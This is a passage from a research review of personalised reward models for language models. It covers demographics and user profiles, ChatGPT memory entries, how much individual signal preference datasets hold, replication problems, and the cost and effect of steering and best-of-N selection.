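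We can infer little about any one person from these differences. The mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose half of all users lean towards formal answers and half towards informal ones, and everyone follows their leaning 80% of the time. Half of users are over 55, and 60% of them lean formal, compared with 40% of younger users. A model given only a user's age can predict 56% of choices, while a model given only one past choice between a formal and an informal answer can predict 68%. A model given both still predicts 68%, because age never outweighs the past choice. For example, a user over 55 who picked the informal answer has a 73% chance of leaning informal. Age makes the predicted probabilities more accurate but does not change which answer the model predicts.

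Research on annotators is mostly consistent with this. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) studied 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people of whether online comments were toxic. Their network had a separate output layer for each annotator, and they added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The shared layers did not significantly improve predictions, and layers for random groups did just as well. The network had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so demographics could still help when no such labels are available.

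*Beyond Demographics* tested that case too, with 2,614 American annotators who rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. For annotators in the training data, a list of age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but an arbitrary ID improved them much more, and adding the list to the ID made no further difference. For new annotators, the list had a negligible effect. Among known annotators, the list mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description works as an ID, and the model can memorise her habits without learning anything about the groups she belongs to.

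*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports the opposite. Demographic information improved predictions of individual annotators' ratings by 10%, while annotator IDs may have made the model worse. Survey answers also improved predictions by 10%, and combining them with demographic information improved predictions by 22%. The contradiction remains unexplained, though the studies used different data and networks.

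Knowing a person's political affiliation can help predict their answers to political questions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's ratings from different kinds of information about them, and measured how much each kind reduced the prediction error for new people. Past ratings helped most on their four large datasets. On a survey of American opinions, demographics were more useful than a written profile of the person's values because of political affiliation. Demographics added little on ratings of hate speech and of toxic chatbot conversations.

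Ryan and colleagues found that a demographic description of the user did not help their 70-billion-parameter judge predict choices between chatbot responses on PRISM. Its accuracy was 53.9% with the description, 54.4% with no information about the user, and 57.8% with selected past choices. With a three-billion-parameter judge, demographics did better than any SynthesizeMe prompt, at 55.0% against 52.2%, perhaps because such a small model learns little from examples.

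*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study to talk to personalised chatbots. The chatbot's prompt contained only demographics for some participants, while for others it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, conversations and ratings. Participants' judgements barely differed between the two kinds of prompt. The study tested prompts for the policy, so a reward model might still make better use of the longer profile.

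Once a model has a good account of someone's values, demographics add almost nothing. *ExpertIVS* (2026) used written narratives to simulate the values of individuals in 12 countries, and removing demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.5%. The effect of a demographic trait also depends on how the model learns about it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), the difference on one dataset between a model's answers for users aged 35 to 54 and for those over 55 was 0.009 when users stated their age, and −0.019 when the model had to infer their age group from a conversation history. This change of sign is hard to explain if the model is applying real knowledge of what older people like.

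### Reading, correcting and storing profiles

One model can use a profile that another wrote, because any language model can read it. GPT-4o-mini benefited from SynthesizeMe prompts written by a three-billion-parameter Llama. Across Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, the method improved on the plain judge in 12 of 14 tests, failing only with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on Chatbot Arena, where they were already the most accurate judges. Stronger models may need the profile less, since Nam and colleagues also found that PLUS summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new PRISM participants from 65.9% to 72.1% but left GPT-4.1's at 74.4%.

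Editing a profile is useful only if the predicted ratings reflect what the profile says. Sorensen and colleagues checked this by giving Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and asking it which belonged together. Gemini matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, where chance would be 50%. Sorensen's and Nam's groups both suggest letting users edit their profiles, but neither tested whether users' corrections improve predictions.

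Putting choices into words also loses information. The value profiles kept just over 70% of what the model could learn from the past ratings. Some of the rest may be taste that is hard to describe, such as a liking for a certain rhythm or kind of joke. That would explain why SynthesizeMe's examples helped more than its personas. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a profile can add information the ratings don't support, because several sets of values may fit the same few ratings and the language model that writes the profile has to guess among them.

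Commercial chatbots already keep written records of their users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored about 80 people who donated their data. Judging by words such as "remember" in their messages, the donors had asked for 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had created the rest on its own. Personal data, as European data protection law defines it, appeared in 28% of entries, and data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, appeared in 7%. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the donors. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. In 52% of entries, ChatGPT had recorded something about the person's mind, such as a wish, a plan or a fear.

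Most entries stayed close to what the user had written. On average, 84% of an entry's words also occurred in the user's messages or earlier memories, and GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased them. It rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of these may have come from uploaded files it did not have access to. One donor asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the donor could have been making a playlist for a friend's birthday. If a reward model read the entry, it would apply the guess to every later question about music, and the user would have to open the memory settings to find out why. A record of the user's opinions can also make a model agree with the user more.

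Asking users directly avoids much of this. In a PRISM-X survey, participants preferred chatbots that learn from their judgements and stated preferences to ones that infer what they want from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Asking also seems to sacrifice little accuracy. On a sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues found that o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a persona it had inferred and 64.2% with the participant's own description of how a chatbot should behave. Adding the persona and the participant's ratings of different qualities to that description raised accuracy to 66.2%.

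## How much per-user signal real preference data contain

A model with 66% accuracy on PRISM gets about a third of people's choices wrong. No model could predict every choice, because people don't always follow their own taste. Personalisation can only reduce the errors that come from lasting differences between people.

### The room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and a ceiling set by each person's own consistency. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* explains this gap with a game in which a player guesses which of two responses a randomly drawn user will prefer. Let p_u be the probability that user u picks the first response, and p̄ the average of p_u over all users. A player who doesn't know the user does best by always guessing the more popular response, which is right with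 probability max(p̄, 1 − p̄). A player who knows the user is right with probability max(p_u, 1 − p_u). Averaged over users, the second probability is at least as large as the first, and the difference is the room for personalisation on that pair.

The table applies this to a choice between a short and a long answer.

| Users who lean towards the short answer | How often users follow their leaning | Best accuracy without knowing the user | Best accuracy knowing the user | Room |
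|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| 60% | 80% | 56% | 80% | 24 points |
| 90% | 80% | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | None |

The best pooled model scores 60% in both the first row and the last, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether personalisation could help.

Measuring the ceiling requires people to judge the same pairs more than once, and preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. Dong and colleagues guess that people's consistency does not exceed 0.9, by analogy with survey research, where a good questionnaire has a reliability coefficient of 0.7 to 0.9. The analogy is loose because that coefficient does not measure how often people repeat their choices. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied a ceiling of about 80%. The same calculation gives 85% for pairs where people had first called one answer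 "much better", and 71% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers left the "slightly better" pairs out of their tests of models because people judged them inconsistently.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) estimates consistency without repeated judgements. It divides the variance of one annotator's ratings of prompts about the same type of harm by the variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests a stable attitude to that harm, while a ratio near 1 suggests a weak attitude or none. But the ratio could also be near 1 because some prompts about that harm are much worse than others and the annotator rightly rates them differently.

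The gap between a real pooled model and the ceiling overstates what personalisation could add, because the pooled model also gets shared preferences wrong. On Reddit TL;DR, a pooled model trained by Lee and colleagues correctly predicted 61% of choices, although each of the five busiest labellers agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different labellers and each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority. Still, much of the pooled model's error on this dataset seems to involve preferences the labellers share, which a better pooled model could predict without knowing who the labeller is.

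### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR. The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate model for each user, a shared model with the user's ID in its prompt, P-RLHF, VPL and GPO. Another method gave a language model the three past choices most relevant to the new question. The reward models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

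P-RLHF was the most accurate on all three datasets and beat the separate models by up to 6%. The separate models came second, but the simulated datasets hold thousands of pairs per user, so this result doesn't apply to someone who has made 15 choices. The gap between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, where users mostly agree, all the methods did about equally well except the language model with past choices in its prompt, which was close to chance on every dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size.

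The two simulated datasets contain different kinds of disagreement. In P-SOUPS, at least 30% of users disagree with the majority on 98% of pairs, and every user agrees with the majority between 51% and 59% of the time. PersonalLLM has that much disagreement on only 16% of pairs. On another 71%, one or two of the eight users disagree with the majority. User 8 agrees with the majority only 33% of the time.

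The pooled model failed to capture user 8's preferences, but a separate model captured them well. P-RLHF only partly succeeded, presumably because its shared parameters mostly fit the other seven users. P-RLHF still had the highest average accuracy, so Dong and colleagues argue that researchers should also report accuracy for each user, especially those in the minority.

The adaptation tests for new users on PersonalLLM used 30, 100 and 300 pairs per person. GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on the full dataset, and clearly beat a pooled model fine-tuned on the new user's pairs. But on P-SOUPS, GPO failed to learn individual preferences regardless of how much data it had. The median PRISM participant also supplied fewer than 30 pairs, the smallest amount tested on PersonalLLM.

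### The personalisation tax

Fine-tuning a reward model on one person's choices can damage abilities it already had. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for reasoning and safety and fine-tuned it on individual users' preference pairs. They measured the effect with RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs that tests reward models on chat, reasoning and safety.

On PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the fine-tuned models predicted their users' choices much better, but their accuracy on the safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. On TL;DR, neither kind of accuracy changed much. The tax therefore appeared on the datasets where users disagreed strongly and personalisation could improve predictions most.

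Part of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from differences between users. The loss is measured against the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on any narrow dataset can make a model forget other things. Fine-tuning a pooled model on the same pairs would show how much of the loss this explains. Some of the simulated tastes also conflict with the tests. One P-SOUPS user prefers whatever a primary-school pupil could understand, and a model that learns this taste may score a correct but technical proof lower.

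### Removing the per-user terms

TL;DR was the only dataset in that comparison with real people's choices. Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual preferences in two others, Community Alignment and PRISM. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), uses an existing reward model called Skywork, which turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). These numbers stay fixed. RBD learns a reward basis V on top of them and splits each user's weights into two parts:

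r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · (w̄ + δ_u)

All users share w̄, and δ_u is user u's difference from it. The weights can be positive or negative. Separate penalties limit the sizes of w̄ and δ_u.

On Community Alignment, Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD was 3.0 points more accurate (standard deviation 0.4 across training runs). Deleting every per-user term changed RBD's accuracy by 0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19), so the whole improvement came from learning what these annotators have in common.

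The penalty on the per-user terms could have suppressed a real effect, so the researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. The per-user terms made no difference at any strength. They also made no difference for the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

Next, the researchers trained RBD's shared weights on 140 users and fitted only δ_u for each of 60 new users. Skywork predicted 63.8% of the new users' choices, and RBD's shared weights alone predicted 66.6%. The table shows the effect of then fitting δ_u for each of them.

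| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | After adaptation | Change (standard deviation over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points (1.3) |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points (1.0) |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points (0.4) |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points (0.3) |

Adaptation lowered average accuracy in every row. The drop with five pairs is no larger than the variation between runs, so its size is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit.

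The shared preferences carry over well to other people in the same dataset, but badly to another dataset. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a reward function to each. The first half's function predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own function predicted 67.2%. The function fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, worse than Skywork's 63.6% on the same pairs. So "shared" here means shared by people who did the same task with similar responses, which is narrower than what people in general prefer.

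It is also hard to say what the shared preferences are. Picking the longer response predicts Community Alignment choices no better than chance, or barely better. The researchers also compared the shared reward with named concepts such as confidence and fluency, using texts that language models had written to differ on one concept at a time. The shared reward weakly matched several concepts, but the measured direction of a concept depended on which model had written the texts. For repetition, texts from two models gave opposite directions.

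### Scoring a user with someone else's representation

A personalised model can beat a pooled one without learning anything about individuals, because it may have more parameters, a better training objective or more suitable data. *VISTA* controls for this with a shuffled-user test on survey answers. If a model predicts a person's choices just as well with a stranger's representation as with their own, the representation contains nothing useful about that particular person.

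Eldagla and colleagues found a difference of about zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment. To check that the method could detect individual taste, they simulated 60 users who liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge the same responses. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct response pairs. A single reward function for all users predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own function predicted 91.1%. Across four runs, a user's own function beat another user's by 40 points on average.

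In a second check using PRISM's real responses, the researchers picked a direction in Skywork's 4,096 numbers, removed any existing preference along it, and planted a new one. Half of the simulated users liked responses high in that direction and half disliked them. With 15 pairs per user, a strong planted preference raised test accuracy from 54% to 83%. Each user's own direction then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single direction fitted to everyone.

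So 15 pairs are enough to find a signal of this kind. But the planted preference was easy to find because it had only two forms, lay along a single direction, and was half the size of a typical difference between two responses. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that Skywork's numbers encode differently. Even among the 60 simulated users, RBD matched only about half to their own planted taste. The study's negative result covers one method, two datasets and one underlying reward model.

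*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applied the same control to human annotators and got a positive result. It gives a language model a few of one annotator's past judgements and has the model predict the next one. On harmlessness, the annotator's own examples were no better than other people's with one example (44.3% against 44.5%), but 4.1 points better with eight (50.1% against 46.0%). On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4.0 points with one example and was 4.2 with eight. The researchers call the individual variation they capture genuine but modest.

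Some of that advantage may reflect annotators' tendency to favour certain labels. Always guessing an annotator's most common label was right 50.2% of the time for harmlessness, slightly more often than *PERSONAJUDGE* on the same items (49.0%). For helpfulness, *PERSONAJUDGE* did better, at 52.7% against 46.4%, so its examples must have conveyed more than which label the annotator used most.

The control also tends to overstate what personalisation gains over a pooled model, because another user's representation can be worse than none. Suppose 90% of users prefer short answers, 10% prefer long ones, and all choose accordingly 80% of the time. A model given the user's own representation predicts 80% of choices correctly, and one given a random other user's predicts 69%, an apparent gain of 11 points. But a pooled model that always predicts the short answer is correct 74% of the time, so the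 gain over pooling is 6 points. A full test should therefore compare the model using the user's own representation with both the same model using another user's and a pooled model.

Topics can also distort the comparison between a person's own representation and a stranger's. If a person's past and held-out pairs both come from conversations about cooking, their own representation may help because it contains information about cooking that a stranger's would lack. Holding out whole topics for each user would reduce this problem.

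### The replication of *LoRe*

These results conflict with *LoRe*, which reported 71.0% on PRISM against 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues ran its published code and found a formatting error. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so rejected responses reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell them apart by punctuation alone. Fixing the error lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, the same as Skywork without further training.

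They also found that the code used the wrong reference. *LoRe* is supposed to keep its reward functions close to Skywork's scoring layer, but the code used a column of an unrelated internal layer instead.

Correspondence with *LoRe*'s researchers indicated that the formatting error had affected the published numbers, but it is unclear by how much. The error should also have helped the pooled model, and both published figures are far below 98%, so it can't have affected the original experiments in quite the same way.

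A separate test by Lee and colleagues also found much smaller gains. They fine-tuned a whole 0.6-billion-parameter language model, whereas the original experiments trained only a layer on top of Skywork. The table compares the two sets of results, averaged over seen and unseen users.

| Dataset | Original: pooled | Original: *LoRe* | Lee and colleagues: pooled | Lee and colleagues: *LoRe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
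| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | 60.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that *LoRe* was 3.2 points less accurate than Skywork. *LoRe* overfitted, ranking 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the held-out ones. RBD ranked 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of the held-out ones correctly. With a single reward function, which leaves little room to memorise, *LoRe* nearly matched Skywork.

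### Gains on real people's choices

Other methods have beaten pooled models on real data, usually by one to five points, although PLUS did so only for people in its training data. VRF, from Lee and colleagues, gained about two points, but this gain may not come from information about the user. When they replaced its uncertainty-aware loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM dropped from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled model. Removing the rule that keeps its reward functions distinct had the same effect. Both parts could improve predictions regardless of who the user is. VRF's lead over PAL, its closest rival, was also largest when each new user supplied only one past choice, which can reveal very little about anyone. Scoring users with each other's representations would show whether the gain depends on information about the user, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

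Ryan and colleagues found a less favourable result for personalised methods on PersonalRewardBench. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama, a pooled reward model predicted 68.3% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM, while the best of GPO, VPL and PAL reached 56.7% and 58.2%. The pooled model had an advantage because it could train on the unfiltered data, including choices from people who had made too few for the other methods to use.

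Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the pooled model raised its accuracy in three of six tests, but all three gains were within the margin of error. Most people in Chatbot Arena had made too few choices for Ryan and colleagues to write a prompt for them, so only 4,169 of its 23,025 training examples had one, compared with 25,878 of 43,532 in PRISM.

### A benchmark built from users' criteria

Researchers can work around the shortage of real signal by building signal into the data. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026; a different benchmark from that of Ryan and colleagues) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that avoided them. The benchmark treats the first as the user's choice, although no user compared the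 two.

The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation. But apart from a few fine-tuned ones, the models had no information about the user, so they could not personalise. Two things may help explain why they still did much better than chance. Ma and colleagues point out that some of the users' criteria are things most people want, and the rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. Human raters scored them 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of five for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 3.4 points lower on the users' own criteria.

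Models given the criteria are almost always right, so each pair contains a strong personal signal. The difficulty is working out the criteria from the user's past. Putting ten of the user's earlier posts into the prompt lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained a second model to guess the criteria from those posts, and giving its guesses to the reward model brought accuracy back to the original level and often above it. Fine-tuned versions of GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe scored between 49% and 68%, but they had only one question per user, which they were not designed for.

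Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that do better on the benchmark pick better responses. Across six reward models, each choosing from 16 candidates, the rank correlation between benchmark score and response quality was 0.26. That is higher than for PersonalRewardBench (0.09) but weak, and six models are too few to rule out chance.

### Why the gains are small

The shortage of data per person explains part of the pattern. Ryan and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, between 2 and 15 choices. Accuracy at each number of choices was measured only on users with at least that many, so differences between light and heavy users may account for some of the rise. On Community Alignment, though, even people with 200 pairs gained nothing from RBD's per-user terms. Those 200 pairs may come from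 fewer than 70 choices among four responses, but that is still many more choices than most users will ever make.

RBD's fixed features may also hide individual taste. Skywork learned its 4,096 numbers from pooled preferences, and RBD can only reweight them. If they contain little information about a joke's tone, no set of weights can represent a liking for dry humour. The planted preference can't rule this out, because the researchers planted it in those same numbers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* supports this explanation, because features learned with user labels worked for simulated users, while refitting the last layer of a pooled model did not. But fixed features are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for every method, and on PRISM *LoRe* still did no better than the pooled model and *PAL* gained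 only 0.7 points.

Another possibility is that people mostly agree about the responses in these datasets. This fits TL;DR well but Community Alignment less well, because Zhang and colleagues designed its responses to differ and found that people's preferences varied widely. We can't check this directly on PRISM, because participants hardly ever judged the same pair of responses.

People can also disagree on every question without differing consistently across questions. One person may want a short answer about train times and a long one about a medical result, while another wants the reverse. Both have real preferences, but neither prefers brevity in general, so their choices would cancel out in a model that learns a single set of weights per person. P-GenRM can represent such people because it builds a separate profile for each question, but it would need past choices on similar questions,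 which makes the shortage of data worse.

Finally, simulated users make personalisation look far easier than it is. Suppose there are two equally large groups who disagree on every pair, and each user always chooses the response their group prefers. One past choice identifies the user's group, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. If instead the groups disagree on only one pair in five, and users choose their group's preferred response 80% of the time, then about one of a user's five past choices will be on a pair that divides the groups. That choice identifies the right group 80% of the time. A model that relies on it correctly predicts 68% of choices on the pairs that divide the groups, up from 50%. Averaged over all pairs, the gain is 3.6 points, compared with 50 in the first case.

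## From a per-user score to a response

A developer can use per-user scores to train a policy, to pick among several responses, or to steer the policy word by word as it writes.

### Training, selecting and steering

The most direct approach is to train a separate policy for each user, but Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, call this computationally infeasible at scale. Training one policy that takes the user representation as an input takes less computation. Poddar and colleagues draw a random vector z for each stretch of training and score the policy's behaviour with the reward for that z, so the policy learns what earns a high score under many different tastes. For a real user, the encoder infers z from a few choices, and the policy needs no further training. They tested such policies only on simulated control tasks, such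 as the maze.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores each one for this user, and the highest-scoring response is returned. The choice is limited to those N responses, so a user who likes dry humour won't get it if all of them are earnest.

Steering, or reward-guided decoding, applies the reward at every token. The policy proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the developer picks the token v with the highest value of

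ln π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r(v | x, text so far, u)

where π is the policy's probability and λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the policy would begin an answer with "Certainly" 60% of the time and "Your" 30% of the time. The difference in the first term is ln 2, or 0.69. If the reward for a user who dislikes small talk is 1 point higher for "Your", steering with λ = 1 picks "Your", but with λ = 0.5 it still picks "Certainly".

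A reward model trained on finished responses may score a half-written one inaccurately. *PAD* (2024) therefore estimates the total future reward that follows from each token. Its reward is a weighted sum, so only the weights change between users. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) uses no separate reward model. It fine-tunes a copy of the policy on the user's data, then takes as the reward for each token the log of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original's. This reward comes from inverting the formula for the best policy under a given reward. The method requires a tuned copy for every user.

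*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores much less. It sorts users into clusters, trains one adapter per cluster, and gives each user a small vector that adjusts the probabilities of the most likely tokens. To learn the vector, it pairs each text the user wrote with the cluster model's text for the same prompt, and treats the user's text as the preferred one. On news headlines, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the headline the user wrote, was 0.146 with no personalisation, 0.148 with the cluster adapter alone and 0.218 with the user vector added. This tests how well the model imitates the way people write, which may differ from what they like to read.

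### The cost for a million users

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) timed a four-billion-parameter policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model on one H100 graphics processor (GPU). The policy took 1,498 milliseconds to generate a headline, and the reward model took 2.3 milliseconds to score one. The table uses these times to estimate the GPU time needed to produce one headline for each of a million users. The steering estimate assumes 20 tokens per headline and ten scored candidates per token.

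| Method | Policy training | GPU-hours for a million headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each user | A million runs | 416 |
| One policy with the user as input | One run | 416 |
| Best of 30 | None | 12,500 |
| Steering | None | 540 |

Generating many responses at once would lower all these figures, but best-of-30 would still produce 30 times as much text. Scoring accounts for only 19 of its 12,500 hours. Rezk and colleagues consider best-of-N too slow for personalised text generation. Steering takes less compute here because headlines are short. A long answer has more tokens for the reward model to score, and each score takes more compute unless the model reuses its earlier computation.

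Reinforcement learning for each user separately would need far more compute than any of these. With just 1,000 practice headlines per user, generation alone would take about 416,000 GPU-hours. One shared policy avoids this, but the developer must retrain it whenever the reward model changes substantially.

Storage depends on how the reward model or policy represents each user. At two bytes per number, storing a 64-number vector for each of a million users takes 128 megabytes, while storing a ten-million-parameter adapter for each takes 20 terabytes. Best-of-N selection and steering need no per-user policy, but they can still need a per-user reward model, like the ones Zhang and He train.

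A single stored vector may also miss preferences that change between topics, which *EXACT* (2026), another steering method, is designed to handle.

### Why one user's scores can outweigh another's

A policy shared by all users trains on all their rewards together, and these may be on different scales. Preference pairs leave the offset of a user's scores arbitrary. The size of the difference between two scores is less arbitrary, because it reflects how consistently the user chooses, but if a user has always picked the briefer response, training can push the scores very far apart. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales. The policy's shared parameters then change mostly to suit the users with the largest scores.

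Their fix replaces each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to a sampled alternative y′:

r̃(x, y, u) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. In the example below, user A's scores are ten times user B's, and training can improve the response for either user.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of three alternatives | 0, 10, 30 | 0, 1, 3 |
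| Score of the current response | 20 | 2 |
| Score of an improved response | 22 | 3 |
| Gain in raw score | 2 | 1 |
| Average probability, current response | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Average probability, improved response | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Improving A's response is worth twice as much as improving B's when measured by raw scores, but almost nothing when measured by probabilities. A's improved response still beats the same two alternatives and loses to the third, whereas B's now ties with the best alternative. A user with hardly any preferences would get values near 0.5 for every response and so have little influence on training, which seems right.

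Poddar and colleagues used 1,000 comparison states sampled from their training data. In the maze, this worked better than leaving the rewards unscaled or dividing them by their maximum. Dividing by their average failed badly, which is unsurprising because the average of scores with an arbitrary offset can be close to zero or negative. For a language model, the comparisons would presumably have to be with other responses to the same prompt, which adds to the computation needed for training.

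Other methods rescale rewards during policy training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses in a group are for the same user, this already removes differences in scale between users. But it also magnifies trivial differences within the group. Rewards of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as if the last response were much better than the first.

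*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences. If these are 0.30 and 0.10, the same four rewards become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In a test of predicting which of four films a user watched next, accuracy rose from 63.79% with GRPO to 65.77%. The reward depended mainly on whether the prediction was correct, so the test did not involve a learned reward model.

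Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, keep a running average and variance of the reward model's scores for each user. These statistics don't require more choices from the user, but the policy must train on each user repeatedly. The paper also rescales the rewards for task quality and personal preference separately before adding them, so a user's large personal scores cannot overwhelm task quality.

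### Does a more accurate reward model steer better?

Most research on personalised reward models reports held-out accuracy without testing whether better predictions produce better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested this for steering. They define policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the steering formula, summed over all of each response's tokens, gives the higher total to the response the user chose. This measure therefore tests the policy and reward model together.

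They ranked the methods by each of the two accuracies and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.08 and 0.31 on Reddit TL;DR, depending on the size of the policy, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. Each value is based on only eight methods, and the tau between two unrelated rankings of eight items often reaches 0.3 by chance. The data are therefore consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

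On TL;DR, a small separate network for each user predicted 76.8% of choices, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%. The policies without any reward scored 62% to 65%, so steering with it made them worse at telling the user's preferred response from the other. *LoRe* reached 82.6% held-out accuracy and 81% policy accuracy, so the two measures can agree. The comparison between steered and unsteered policies is flawed because the steered score is a sum of log probabilities, while the unsteered score is an average per token. A sum tends to favour shorter responses, whoever the user is.

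Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that already exist. To test what the steered policy writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred title is the researcher's own, and the rejected one comes from a similar paper. They compared generated titles with the real ones. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter policy, with ROUGE-1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

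| Method | Held-out accuracy | ROUGE-1 of generated titles |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| Steering with a pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Steering with *LoRe* | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Steering with a variant of *LoRe* | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| User's past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| User's most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 20-point gap in accuracy made no difference to the titles, and two reward models with the same accuracy led to titles five ROUGE-1 points apart. But a pair in Pref-LaMP tests whether a title fits the abstract at least as much as whether it fits the researcher's taste, which may be why a pooled model does so well. Several reward models also led to almost identical ROUGE-1 scores at every policy size. Perhaps they rarely changed which token came next, in which case the experiment hardly tested how well they score titles.

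Putting examples in the prompt, which needs no reward model, worked best for policies with three billion parameters or more. At half a billion parameters, it did slightly worse than no personalisation.

Rezk and colleagues also show that steering can look successful when it isn't. They used each reward model to compare the titles it had steered with unsteered ones. The pooled model scored its steered titles higher 99.9% of the time, although they were only half a point closer to the real titles than the unsteered ones were. Steering selects text that the reward model scores highly, so a high score from the same model is no evidence of quality.

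Scores on the benchmark of Ma and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the quality of responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. This is somewhat higher than the correlation for best-of-N selection, but still modest.

### When more candidates do not help

Zhang and He examined why best-of-N selection fails with personalised reward models. Their policy already had relevant examples of the user's writing in its prompt, so they tested what selection adds to the method that Rezk and colleagues recommend. They used five writing tasks and treated ROUGE against the user's own text as the true reward. A perfect selector's average reward grows roughly as

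μ + σ · c · √(ln N)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the candidates' true rewards, and c is a constant. The gains diminish quickly. Going from 1 candidate to 5 brings 69% of the improvement that 30 would bring. A real reward model obtains only a fraction of this, roughly equal to the correlation ρ between its scores and the true rewards. If ρ is zero, extra candidates are useless, and if it is negative, they do harm.

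Zhang and He define two failures in terms of this correlation:

- **User-level collapse:** the correlation for a user is below 0.1, typically because the reward model gives all that user's candidates nearly the same score.
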